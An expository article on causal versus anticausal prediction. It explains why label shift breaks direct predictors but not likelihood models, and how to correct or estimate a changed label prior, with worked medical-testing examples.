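# Causal versus anticausal prediction: when modelling P(X|Y) and inverting it is more robust than predicting the label directly

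## Background: predicting effects from causes and causes from effects

In supervised machine learning, a model learns to predict a label Y from features X using examples where both are recorded. This setup does not specify whether X causes Y or Y causes X. In a causal task, the features cause the label, so the model predicts an effect from its cause. In an anticausal task, the label causes the features, so the model predicts a cause from its effects, as when a diagnostic program infers a disease from its symptoms.

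In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues drew this distinction. They advised that, for an anticausal task, it is generally better to model how the label produces the features and then invert that model than to predict the label from the features directly. They reasoned that the way the label produces the features should stay the same when the labels become more or less common, while the relationship used to predict the label directly should change. Both the advice and the objections to it rest on a small amount of probability theory.

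### One distribution, two factorisations

Suppose a clinic has recorded whether each of 1,000 patients had influenza (the label) and whether they had a fever (the only feature). The counts here are invented.

| | Fever | No fever | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No influenza | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the share of patients in each of the four inner cells; for example, 8% had both influenza and a fever. A marginal distribution describes one variable alone. P(Y) is 10% for influenza, and P(X) is 17% for fever. A conditional distribution describes one variable among patients who share a value of the other. Among the influenza patients, 80% had a fever, so P(fever | influenza) is 0.80. Among the feverish patients, 80 out of 170 had influenza, so P(influenza | fever) is about 0.47. People often confuse these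 two conditional probabilities.

Multiplying a marginal by the matching conditional gives back the joint distribution, and there are two ways to do it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the clinic, 0.17 × 0.47 and 0.10 × 0.80 both come to 0.08. Dividing the two products by P(X) yields Bayes' rule:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X)

P(Y) is the prior, the label distribution before seeing the features, and P(Y|X) is the posterior, the label distribution after seeing them. P(X|Y) is called the likelihood when we compare labels for fixed observed features. The denominator is the sum of P(X|Y) P(Y) over all labels. It is the same for every label and only makes the posterior sum to one. With two labels, odds are often easier to use. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed features are under one label than under the other.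 Fever is eight times as probable with influenza as without it (0.80 against 0.10), and the prior odds of influenza are 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 8 to 9, which is again a probability of 0.47.

A direct predictor, which most of the literature calls discriminative, outputs P(Y|X) or just the label. An example is a neural network that takes in an image and returns a probability for each of the ten digits. A generative classifier models P(X|Y) for each label and uses Bayes' rule to get its prediction. The naive Bayes spam filter, the classic example, estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, treats the words as independent given the label, and combines the result with the overall share of spam. The choice between direct and generative models is separate from whether the task is causal or anticausal. Most image classifiers, for example, are direct predictors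 used for anticausal tasks.

If the population doesn't change, the choice of factorisation makes no difference to what a perfect model would predict. Storkey (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, points out that many forms of model are statistically equivalent in a static environment, including ones that get the causal order backwards. They stop being equivalent when the environment changes, because each factorisation then leads to a different assumption about what has stayed the same.

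Suppose that a month later 31% of the clinic's patients have a fever, and none has been tested for influenza yet. Someone who assumes that P(X|Y) hasn't changed since the old records will conclude that 30% of patients now have influenza, and that a feverish patient has it with probability 0.77. Someone who assumes instead that P(Y|X) hasn't changed will conclude that only about 16% have influenza, and that the probability for a feverish patient is still 0.47. The old records fit both conclusions equally well. The first is right if an epidemic has arrived, but the second may be right if a neighbouring clinic has started sending over its feverish patients, whatever their illness.

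### What makes a factorisation causal

The epidemic and the referrals differ in how the new data came about, and describing that difference requires a notion of cause. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) defines cause through intervention. One variable has a causal effect on another if forcing the first to take different values changes the distribution of the second. Infecting people with influenza would make more of them feverish, but lowering a fever with a drug does not remove the infection. A causal graph represents this as an arrow between two nodes, influenza → fever.

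Schölkopf and colleagues put the same thing as an equation, with C for the cause and E for the effect:

E = φ(C, N_E)

Here φ is a fixed function, and N_E is noise, meaning everything else that influences the effect, such as the patient's age or the paracetamol they took that morning. The function and the noise together determine the mechanism, P(E|C), which is the distribution of the effect given its cause. The mechanism is therefore P(Y|X) in a causal task and P(X|Y) in an anticausal task. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write such equations with the programmer's assignment sign, ":=", as a reminder that the right-hand side produces the left and that the terms cannot be rearranged to make the effect produce the cause. The noise must also be independent of the cause, which rules out a hidden third factor that drives both.

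The causal factorisation is then P(C) P(E|C), the distribution of the cause times the mechanism. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate its appeal with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but the average temperature at a given altitude may be rather similar in both, since the same physics produces it. Factorising the joint distribution into P(altitude) and P(temperature | altitude) therefore isolates a part that carries over from one country to the other, which the reverse factorisation into P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature) does not.

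Without further assumptions, no amount of passively collected data on two variables can show which one causes the other, or whether something else causes both. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) illustrates this with the correlation between storks and births, which could arise because storks bring babies, because babies attract storks, or because economic development drives both. Likewise, we know the causal direction in the clinic's table from medicine, not from the data alone.

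### The independent-mechanisms assumption

A causal graph alone does not guarantee that anything stays fixed when the population changes. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore add the assumption of independent mechanisms, under which the distribution of a cause, P(C), and the mechanism that produces the effect from it, P(E|C), carry no information about each other and can change separately. A change in P(E|C) then gives no reason to expect a change in P(C), and vice versa.

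Schölkopf and von Kügelgen split this independence into a part about influence and a part about information. In the clinic, the first means that an epidemic does not change how the body reacts to the virus. The second means that knowing how many patients have influenza does not help in guessing how often influenza causes a fever. The independence is between the distribution of influenza and the distribution of fever given influenza, so influenza and fever can still depend strongly on each other. Schölkopf uses compression to define the second part exactly. Two mechanisms are independent if having the shortest possible description of one does not allow a shorter description of the other.

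The assumption is asymmetric. In the backward factorisation, P(fever) and P(influenza | fever) both depend on the same prior and the same mechanism, so they usually carry information about each other, and an epidemic changes both. The 2012 advice grew out of this asymmetry.

Schölkopf traces the idea to the econometrician Haavelmo, who assumed in 1944 that changing one equation in a structural model leaves the others unchanged. This is still an assumption about the world and does not follow from probability theory alone. *Causal Inference* (2025) derives it from independent noise terms and the autonomy of each equation, but those are assumptions too. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) describes it as "an additional conjecture about the organization of nature", beyond what a causal model already means.

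Schölkopf and colleagues find it plausible that the prior is independent of the mechanism when the mechanism is natural and "does not care what we feed into it". This independence can fail, for example when a vaccination campaign reduces the number of infections and also makes the remaining ones milder, changing both the prior and the mechanism. Schölkopf's own counterexample is the Beuchet chair, an optical illusion in which two separate objects look like a single chair from one particular spot. Vision normally relies on an object's shape being independent of the viewer's position, but here someone has deliberately matched the two.

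### Splicing and handwritten digits

The 2012 paper's example of a causal task is predicting a splicing pattern (the label, Y) from the genomic sequence that causes it (the features, X). In splicing, a cell cuts some stretches out of the RNA copy of a gene and joins the rest. Schölkopf and colleagues suppose that evolution has kept the basic mechanism stable, so that P(Y|X) is the same across species even though the sequences and their statistics differ.

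The experiment they cite, reported in *An Empirical Analysis of Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Genomic Sequence Analysis*, trained classifiers to recognise one type of splice site in the worm *C. elegans* and tested them on four other organisms. Schweikert, Widmer and colleagues were more cautious in allowing P(Y|X) to differ between species, because they expected the splicing machinery to have diverged with evolutionary distance. For *C. remanei*, a close relative, it took nearly as many training examples from that species as the 100,000 from *C. elegans* to match the *C. elegans* classifier. For the plant *A. thaliana*, whose lineage split off more than 1,600 million years ago, less than a tenth as many were enough to outperform the *C. elegans* classifier.

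A slowly changing mechanism would produce this result, but the comparison does not rule out other explanations. The sequences also differ between species, and the study used deliberately simple classifiers, which can lose accuracy on unfamiliar inputs even when P(Y|X) is unchanged. Stability across species is probably best treated as an approximation that gets worse with evolutionary distance.

Schölkopf and colleagues use handwritten digit recognition as their example of anticausal prediction. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention causes a hand movement that leaves an image on paper. The label is the intended digit, so it causes the pixels. P(X|Y) describes how people draw the digit they intend, and P(Y) describes how often they intend each digit, which probably differs between, say, postcodes and prices. Schölkopf and colleagues concede that inferring a cause from its effect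 may seem unnatural, but many machine learning tasks require it. Other tasks are harder to classify as causal or anticausal, since some features can be causes of the label while others are its effects.

### Kinds of shift

Problems arise when a model is used on data whose distribution differs from that of its training data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) points out that adapting to such a change is impossible without some assumption about how the joint distribution changes. The usual assumptions hold one conditional distribution fixed.

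Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. In Storkey's example, a model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer from their smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk for a person with given habits.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, the share of spam in an inbox may double while spammers keep using the same words. Storkey calls this prior probability shift, and *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) calls it target shift.

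Conditional shift is a change in P(X|Y). In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) give the example of hospitals whose imaging equipment represents the same underlying pathology differently. They call this "anti-causal features shift", but only when P(Y) stays the same. The 2013 paper restricts "conditional shift" in the same way and calls a change in both P(Y) and P(X|Y) "generalized target shift". The broader sense of conditional shift, which allows P(Y) to change too, is more useful for judging the 2012 advice, because that advice depends on P(X|Y) staying the same whether or not P(Y) changes.

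If mechanisms are independent and only the distribution of the cause changes, a causal task undergoes covariate shift and an anticausal task undergoes label shift. These pairings are expected but not guaranteed, because both shifts are defined only in terms of distributions. For example, a clinic that receives its neighbour's feverish patients may undergo covariate shift when predicting influenza from fever, even though influenza causes fever. Butler and colleagues warn that a change in P(Y|X) can come from an altered mechanism, a hidden common cause or the way patients entered the data, and that each calls for a different remedy.

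The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that label shift and covariate shift can both hold when the features completely determine the label. For example, if every handwritten digit were perfectly legible, P(Y|X) would be 1 for the digit written and 0 for the other nine, and changing how often people write each digit would not alter it.

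## Why a change in the label distribution breaks P(Y|X) but not P(X|Y)

If the label causes the features and no hidden factor influences both, the independent-mechanisms assumption gives us no reason to expect P(X|Y) to change when P(Y) does. But P(Y|X) depends on P(Y) by Bayes' rule, so it generally changes too. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore advised in 2012 that, "generally speaking", one should start from P(X|Y).

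Even if the assumption holds, the argument does not fully support the advice to model P(X|Y) and invert it. It shows that a model of P(Y|X) needs updating when P(Y) changes, but not that the update requires a model of P(X|Y).

Storkey had already made the central point in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. If the label causes the features and someone fits a model of P(Y|X) anyway, that model stops being valid when P(Y) changes, however well it described the training data. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models*, a working paper that preceded the 2012 one, gave a recipe for this situation. It keeps the old P(X|Y), multiplies it by the new label distribution P′(Y), and rescales the result so that the posterior sums to one:

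P′(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P′(Y) / Σ P(X|y) P′(y), summing over all labels y

The advice to model P(X|Y) first appeared in the 2012 paper. Statisticians still use the same reasoning. For example, *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) cites that paper to justify assuming label shift when the label causes the features.

### Where the label distribution enters

Take a task with two labels, 1 and 0, and a patient, image or message with features x. Bayes' rule gives the posterior for each label:

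P(1|x) = P(x|1) P(1) / P(x)

P(0|x) = P(x|0) P(0) / P(x)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(x):

P(1|x) / P(0|x) = [P(x|1) / P(x|0)] × [P(1) / P(0)]

The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The likelihood ratio depends only on the mechanism, P(X|Y), and the prior odds depend only on the label distribution, P(Y). If P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not, the posterior odds change by the same factor for every x, which is the new prior odds divided by the old ones. With more than two labels, the same rule holds for each pair, though the factor differs between pairs.

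So with two labels, P(Y|X) changes at every x except where the features rule out one of the labels, as they do for the perfectly legible digits.

A stable mechanism therefore does not guarantee a stable predictor, a problem for methods that search for one. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, trains on data from several environments, such as book reviews and tweets, and looks for features on which a single predictor is optimal in all of them. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that this aim conflicts with Bayes' rule when the task is anticausal and label proportions differ between environments, because each environment then generally needs its own predictor. In their own anticausal experiment, classifying film descriptions as thrillers or romances, they kept the two genres equally common throughout. The method beat ordinary training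 there, but they take this as evidence only for tasks with stable label proportions.

### A disease test at two prevalences

Suppose a test is positive for 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and negative for 95% of people who don't (its specificity). The test result is the only feature, so these two numbers describe P(X|Y) completely. A positive result is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely with the disease as without it.

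In a specialist clinic where half of the patients have the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so the posterior odds after a positive result are 18 to 1, a probability of 94.7%. In a screening programme where 1% of people have the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 18 to 99, a probability of 15.4%. Counting people gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 people screened, 90 of the 100 with the disease test positive, and so do 495 of the 9,900 healthy people, so only 90 of the 585 people who test positive have the disease.

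A direct predictor trained in the clinic would learn to output 94.7% for a positive result, and would still output that in the screening programme. Someone who had recorded the sensitivity and specificity instead would only need the new prevalence to calculate the correct probability.

Doctors often make this adjustment without calculating anything. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, gives the example of troponin, a blood marker used to diagnose heart attacks. A general practitioner and a cardiologist interpret the same troponin result differently because heart attacks are not equally common among their patients.

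The same arithmetic led the World Health Organization to change its guidance on HIV testing. WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) includes modelled results for a strategy that diagnoses HIV after two consecutive positive tests. When 10% of the people tested have HIV, 99.6% of the positive diagnoses are correct, but when 0.5% have it, only 91.2% are. The tests are no worse in the second case; per 100,000 people tested, false positives barely change, from 43 to 48, while true positives drop from about 9,880 to about 490. WHO requires at least 99% of positive diagnoses to be correct, and in most testing services fewer than 5% of people now test positive. Since 2019 it has therefore recommended three consecutive positive tests in all countries, which makes 99.8% of positive diagnoses correct when 0.5% of the people tested have HIV. A retrospective study in Nigeria supports the modelling,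 finding that 94% of two-test diagnoses were correct where 1.4% of people had HIV.

All these calculations treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, recommend this for practical purposes, but note that features of the study or the population can make both vary with prevalence. Habibzadeh cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, covering 416 studies, which found that higher prevalence was associated with lower specificity but almost unchanged sensitivity. A fixed P(X|Y) is therefore an approximation even for diagnostic tests, the textbook case of label shift.

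### Two overlapping classes

Many features are measurements on a scale. Suppose that a blood marker x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of +1 in people with a disease and −1 in people without it. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

[(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / 2 = 2x

and taking logarithms of the odds rule gives

log posterior odds = 2x + log prior odds

Logistic regression, a standard direct predictor, would fit this line, with a slope of 2 and an intercept equal to the log prior odds of the training data. A change in P(Y) makes the intercept wrong but leaves the slope right.

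If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule is to predict disease whenever the log posterior odds are above zero. When 50% of people have the disease, this puts the threshold at x = 0, and the rule is wrong for 15.9% of people. If the share then falls to 10%, the log prior odds become log(1/9) = −2.20 and the best threshold moves to x = 1.10. The old threshold is still wrong for 15.9% of people, which is worse than the 10% error from predicting that nobody has the disease. The new threshold reduces the error to 7.0%.

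However, the new threshold misses 54% of the people with the disease, compared with 16% for the old one. If missing a case were nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at 10% prevalence would again be 0, but at 50% prevalence it would have been −1.10, so the change in prevalence would still move it by 1.10.

Because the slope doesn't change, the ranking of patients by risk stays the same. A hospital that only wants to call in the hundred patients at highest risk could keep using the old model, but one that needs actual probabilities could not. For example, the probability of disease for a patient with x = 0.5 drops from 73% to 23%.

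In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) found the same problems in neural networks trained on 30 medical image tasks, including X-rays, endoscopy and microscopy. They compared a test set with equally common classes to others in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. The networks' calibration generally got worse as the imbalance grew, and thresholds tuned on the balanced set no longer gave the best decisions. Recalibrating the networks with the new class frequencies reduced the loss from their decisions by 25% on average. Some of that gain may have come from fixing poor calibration unrelated to the shift, which is common in neural networks.

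Godau and colleagues created the imbalance by subsampling the images, which keeps P(X|Y) the same by design. Their experiment therefore shows the harm from ignoring a change in P(Y), but not how often real hospitals differ only in P(Y). Few researchers seem to guard against even this simpler problem. Of 53 research works that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

### A continuous label

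The label can also be a number. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with X = Y + noise, where Y and the noise are independent and both uniformly distributed. For instance, X might be the reading of an imprecise thermometer and Y the true temperature. They compare E(X|Y), the average reading for a given true temperature, with E(Y|X), the average true temperature for a given reading.

Let Y be uniform between 0 and 2, and the noise uniform between −½ and ½. The noise averages zero, so E(X|Y) is simply Y, a straight line. In the other direction, a reading of x only shows that the true value is within ½ of x. In the middle of the range this leaves an interval centred on x, so the best guess is x itself. Near the ends, part of the interval falls outside the possible values of Y, and the best guess shifts inwards:

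- For x between −½ and ½, E(Y|X = x) = x/2 + ¼.
- For x between ½ and 1½, E(Y|X = x) = x.
- For x between 1½ and 2½, E(Y|X = x) = x/2 + ¾.

The line has bends at ½ and 1½. These come from the limits of P(Y) as well as from the noise, so they move when P(Y) does. If Y becomes uniform between 1 and 3, the bends move to 1½ and 2½:

| Reading x | Best guess, Y between 0 and 2 | Best guess, Y between 1 and 3 |
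|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2.0 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 2.5 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

A regression of Y on X fitted to the old data would be wrong for most of these readings, even though the thermometer works as before. The description of the thermometer, "the true value plus an error of up to ½", still holds.

E(Y|X) has a middle section in this example only because Y and the noise have different widths. If Y were uniform between 0 and 1, as wide as the noise, E(Y|X) would be the straight line x/2 + ¼. Even this simple line would depend on P(Y), since moving Y to the range between 1 and 2 would raise it by ½.

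### When the old prior does little harm

A new prior changes a prediction only if the likelihood ratio lies between the old and new decision thresholds. In the blood-marker example, if both kinds of error are equally bad, the likelihood ratio needed to predict disease rises from 1 to 9 when the prevalence falls from 50% to 10%. This changes the prediction only for people with x between 0 and 1.10, about 16% of the total. If the two means were +3 and −3 instead, the same fall in prevalence would change the prediction for only about 0.1% of people. Keeping the old threshold would then give an error rate of 0.13% instead of 0.08%, which hardly matters for most purposes.

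Some image classifiers separate their classes about this clearly. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a network that detects the parasite that causes Chagas disease. The network scores most images without the parasite below 0.2 and most images with it above 0.8. If the scores are calibrated and the threshold is 0.5, halving the prior odds would change decisions only for the few images that score between 0.50 and 0.67.

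A much larger change would still make the network's scores misleading. The network's reported accuracy figures imply that about two thirds of its test images contain the parasite. If only 1% did, as could easily happen when screening a whole population, the prior odds would be about 200 times lower. Even an image with a score of 0.99 would then have only about a one in three chance of containing the parasite.

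How much the prior matters also depends on how certain a decision has to be. In WHO's figures, two consecutive positive HIV tests have a likelihood ratio of about 2,000. After two such results, a person is more likely than not to have HIV if more than about 0.05% of the people tested have it. But the probability reaches WHO's 99% standard only if more than about 4.6% have it, which is close to the 5% prevalence below which WHO already recommended a third test before 2019.

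### The mirror case: when the features cause the label

In a causal task, by contrast, Y is the effect of X, and the expected change is covariate shift, in which P(Y|X) stays the same. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) adds that P(X|Y) generally does not stay the same in this case. The direct predictor therefore already models the stable distribution, and there is no robustness reason to model P(X|Y).

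Following the anticausal recipe in a causal task can make predictions much less accurate. Storkey's example of smoking and lung cancer shows this, here with invented numbers. Suppose 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop the disease, and a smoking ban reduces the share of smokers from 30% to 10%. The overall rate of lung cancer falls from 3.7% to 1.9%, but a smoker's risk is still 10%. Someone who mistakes this for label shift would keep the old P(X|Y), insert the new rate of 1.9%, and conclude that a smoker's risk is now 5.3%. This estimate is wrong because P(X|Y) has also changed, with the share of smokers among lung cancer patients falling from 81% to 53%.

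The stability of P(Y|X) also depends on there being no hidden factor that influences both variables. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) proves that when the distribution of such a factor changes, P(Y|X) can change even if every mechanism stays the same. For example, a person's trade might affect both how much they smoke and how much asbestos they breathe in. If the mix of trades changes, the cancer rate among smokers can change too, even though smoke and asbestos affect the lungs just as before.

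Even when P(Y|X) is stable, a model of it may need refitting. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that learning from limited data may favour a simple function that fits well where the training features were common but not where the new ones are. Suppose a car's braking distance in metres is the square of its speed in km/h divided by 200. An engineer fits a straight line to data from city driving, with speeds spread evenly between 0 and 50 km/h. The line is never wrong by more than about 2 metres at those speeds, but at 100 km/h it predicts 23 metres when the true distance is 50. Refitting the line to speeds between 80 and 120 km/h reduces the largest error in that range to about 1.3 metres.

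The braking mechanism did not change, and the engineer had to refit only because a straight line cannot represent it. A quadratic curve fitted to accurate city data would have worked on the motorway without refitting. But under label shift in an anticausal task, even a perfect model of the old P(Y|X) becomes wrong when P(Y) changes.

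## Replacing the old label distribution, with or without a model of P(X|Y)

Someone who has trained a direct predictor can correct it for a new label distribution without modelling P(X|Y). The correction is exact if only P(Y) has changed and the predictor is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. This is a serious objection to the 2012 advice, because a change in P(Y) alone is the case that motivated that advice.

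### Reweighting a direct predictor

The recipe that Schölkopf and colleagues gave for this case multiplies the old P(X|Y) by the new label distribution. Bayes' rule expresses that old P(X|Y) in terms of the direct predictor's output:

P(x|y) = P(y|x) P(x) / P(y)

Substituting this into the recipe puts P(x) into every term, so it cancels:

P′(y|x) = P(y|x) [P′(y) / P(y)] / Σ P(k|x) [P′(k) / P(k)], summing over all labels k

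Replacing the old label distribution means multiplying each label's old predicted probability by the ratio of the label's new frequency to its old one, then rescaling the results to sum to one.

In the disease test example, a direct predictor trained in the clinic, where half of the patients had the disease, learned to output 94.7% after a positive result. To adjust this for the screening programme, where 1% have the disease, we multiply 0.947 by 0.01/0.50 and the remaining 0.053 by 0.99/0.50. This gives 0.019 and 0.104. Dividing 0.019 by their sum gives a 15.4% probability of disease after a positive result, which matches the earlier calculation without using the test's sensitivity or specificity.

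Replacing the old label distribution works without a model of P(X|Y) because the direct predictor has implicitly learned the likelihood ratio. Dividing its posterior odds by the prior odds of its training data recovers the ratio of 18. A full model of P(X|Y) also describes how unusual the features are overall, but that factor is the same for every label and doesn't affect the posterior.

### Case-control sampling

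Epidemiologists rely on the same fact in case-control studies. A random sample of the population would contain too few people with the disease, so they recruit people with it (the cases) and people without it (the controls) in a proportion they choose, often half and half. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives such studies as an example of training data with the wrong label distribution.

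Suppose a researcher fits a logistic regression to a case-control sample:

log posterior odds = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

As with the blood marker, the slopes b₁, b₂ and so on hold for the whole population, and only the intercept needs changing:

new a = old a + log(prior odds in the population) − log(prior odds in the study)

If half the participants are cases but only 1% of the population has the disease, the intercept falls by log 99, or about 4.6. The same kind of adjustment for a neural network with many classes adds log [P′(y)/P(y)] to each class's score before the network turns the scores into probabilities.

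None of this requires the label to cause the features. In a case-control study of smoking and lung cancer, the features cause the label, but the researchers select people by their label. P(X|Y) in the study can therefore match P(X|Y) in the population, but only if selection within each group does not depend on the features. If the researchers recruit their controls from a heart ward, those controls will probably smoke more than other people without lung cancer, and changing the model's intercept cannot correct for this.

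Machine learning researchers also change the label distribution on purpose. Lipton, Wang and Smola observe in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that developers commonly train vision systems on equally frequent classes, although classes in real tasks are rarely balanced. Label shift is then present from the first day of use, even if the real class frequencies never change.

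### What the correction requires

The correction requires a calibrated classifier as well as a fixed P(X|Y). Suppose a network trained on balanced classes outputs 0.99 for patients of whom only 90% have the disease in the balanced population, an error of nine percentage points. At a prevalence of 1%, reweighting multiplies the odds by 1/99. The correct odds fall from 9:1 to 9:99, which is a probability of 8.3%, but the network's odds fall from 99:1 to 99:99, which is a probability of 50%.

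A generative classifier can fail in the same way. Suppose two words always occur together, in both spam and legitimate mail, and each is three times as common in spam. The pair is then also three times as common in spam, but naive Bayes treats the words as independent and calculates a likelihood ratio of nine instead of three. Changing the prior afterwards doesn't correct this error, so modelling P(X|Y) helps only if the model is accurate enough to give the right ratios.

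The training data must also contain every class that can occur in the new population. If a disease was absent from the training data, its old prior and old posterior are both zero, and the correction divides zero by zero. A generative classifier could not have learned P(X|Y) for that disease either, but someone could add a model of it later without changing the models of the other classes.

An alternative to reweighting the outputs is to retrain the model with each training example weighted by P′(y)/P(y), so that examples of a class count twice as much if the class has become twice as common. Lipton and colleagues recommended this in 2018. Later work found that such weights affect deep neural networks less than expected, and Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) add in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that the effect fades as training continues. Reweighting the outputs avoids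 this problem and takes almost no computation.

### Estimating an unknown prior by expectation-maximisation

So far we have assumed that the new P(Y) is known, for instance from a national survey. But often the only new data are unlabelled features, such as X-rays from a hospital that has not yet confirmed any diagnoses. Saerens and colleagues introduced a procedure for this case that needs only the classifier's outputs and the old label distribution. It is an example of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the missing data and re-estimating whatever depends on them.

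Suppose that half of the training patients had a disease, and that a calibrated classifier gives four new patients, A to D, probabilities of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their average is 0.35, which suggests that the disease has become rarer. But the classifier calculated these probabilities with a prior of 0.50, so they are too high, and so is their average. The procedure goes on as follows:

1. Take 0.35 as the new prior and reweight the four outputs. For patient A, this means multiplying 0.8 by 0.35/0.50 and 0.2 by 0.65/0.50, which gives 0.56 and 0.26, and therefore a probability of 0.56/0.82 = 0.68.
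2. Average the four reweighted probabilities. The result, 0.26, is the next estimate of the prior.
3. Reweight the classifier's original outputs with the new estimate, average again, and continue until the estimate stops changing.

| Prior used | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
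| … | | | | | |
| 0.089 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.089 |

At 0.089 the average equals the prior that produced it, and the procedure stops. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the prevalence under which the four patients' features are most probable. Finding it seems to call for P(X|Y), but the features' probability under a candidate prior P′ is proportional to

Π Σ P(k|x) P′(k) / P(k), multiplying over patients and summing over labels k

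and the classifier supplies everything in this expression except P′. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that its logarithm is concave. The procedure therefore cannot get stuck at an estimate that is only locally the best.

Four patients are far too few for a reliable estimate. Their features are only 1.7 times as probable at a prevalence of 8.9% as at the old 50%.

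### Estimating it from the confusion matrix

Expectation-maximisation relies on the classifier's probabilities. Lipton and colleagues proposed black box shift estimation, which can work with predicted labels alone, even if the classifier is biased or uncalibrated. The method uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier predicts each label for cases of each true label.

Suppose that, on held-out data from the old population, a classifier predicts disease for 90% of the people who have it (the hit rate) and for 20% of those who don't (the false-alarm rate). In the new population it predicts disease for 34% of people. If s is the true share of people with the disease, then

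0.34 = 0.9 s + 0.2 (1 − s)

and so s = 0.14 / 0.7 = 0.20. The two rates carry over because the prediction depends only on the features, and the features of people with a given label are distributed as before. The clinic example in the background section used the same calculation, with fever as the classifier.

With more labels, there is one such equation for each predicted label. In matrix form, the predicted shares equal the confusion matrix times the true shares, so multiplying the predicted shares by the inverse of the matrix recovers the true shares. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used the same estimator in 1966. The paper's additions included error bounds, a statistical test for label shift, and experiments on high-dimensional images.

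In those experiments, Lipton and colleagues compared their black box method with kernel mean matching, which represents P(X|Y) explicitly and looks for the label weights that best reproduce the new features. On handwritten digits, the kernel method's error shrank more slowly as the data grew, and it required too much computation to run on more than about 8,000 examples. The black box method used a classifier to reduce each image to a single predicted label, so its computation and accuracy did not depend on the number of pixels.

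### When the features do not determine the prior

If the hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 0.5, the classifier would predict disease for half of the people whatever the true share, and the equation would have no unique solution. With more labels, the problem can be harder to spot. If a classifier gives the same mix of predictions for influenza and for a cold, we may be able to estimate from its predictions how many people have one or the other, but not how many have influenza.

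In 2012, Schölkopf and colleagues stated the general condition that P(X|Y) must be injective, meaning that no two different label distributions produce the same feature distribution. When features and labels each take finitely many values, P(X|Y) is a matrix, and it is injective exactly when it has full rank, so that no label's feature distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. For example, if the features of a third disease were distributed like an even mixture of the first two, a population with only the third disease would have the same feature distribution as one split evenly between the other two. No method could tell these populations apart from unlabelled features alone.

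The confusion matrix must also have full rank. This requirement is stricter because a classifier can discard distinctions that the features contain. For example, it may never predict a rare disease, even though it gives that disease a higher probability for patients who have it. In such cases, Lipton and colleagues suggest using the average predicted probabilities instead of the predicted labels, or merging the classes that the classifier cannot separate.

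*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) lists full rank and the presence of every class in training as the two conditions for these estimators. But a classifier that only just meets the first condition may still be useless in practice. In the two-label case, the estimate is

s = (share predicted positive − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

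so any error in the share predicted positive grows when the two rates are close together. With 400 new patients and the classifier above, the sampling error of the predicted share is about 2.4 percentage points. Dividing by 0.7 turns this into an error of 3.4 points in the estimated prevalence. If the hit rate were 0.55 and the false-alarm rate 0.45, the sampling error would be about 2.5 points, and dividing by 0.1 would turn it into 25. The estimate could even be negative, for example −10% if the classifier predicted disease for 44% of the patients.

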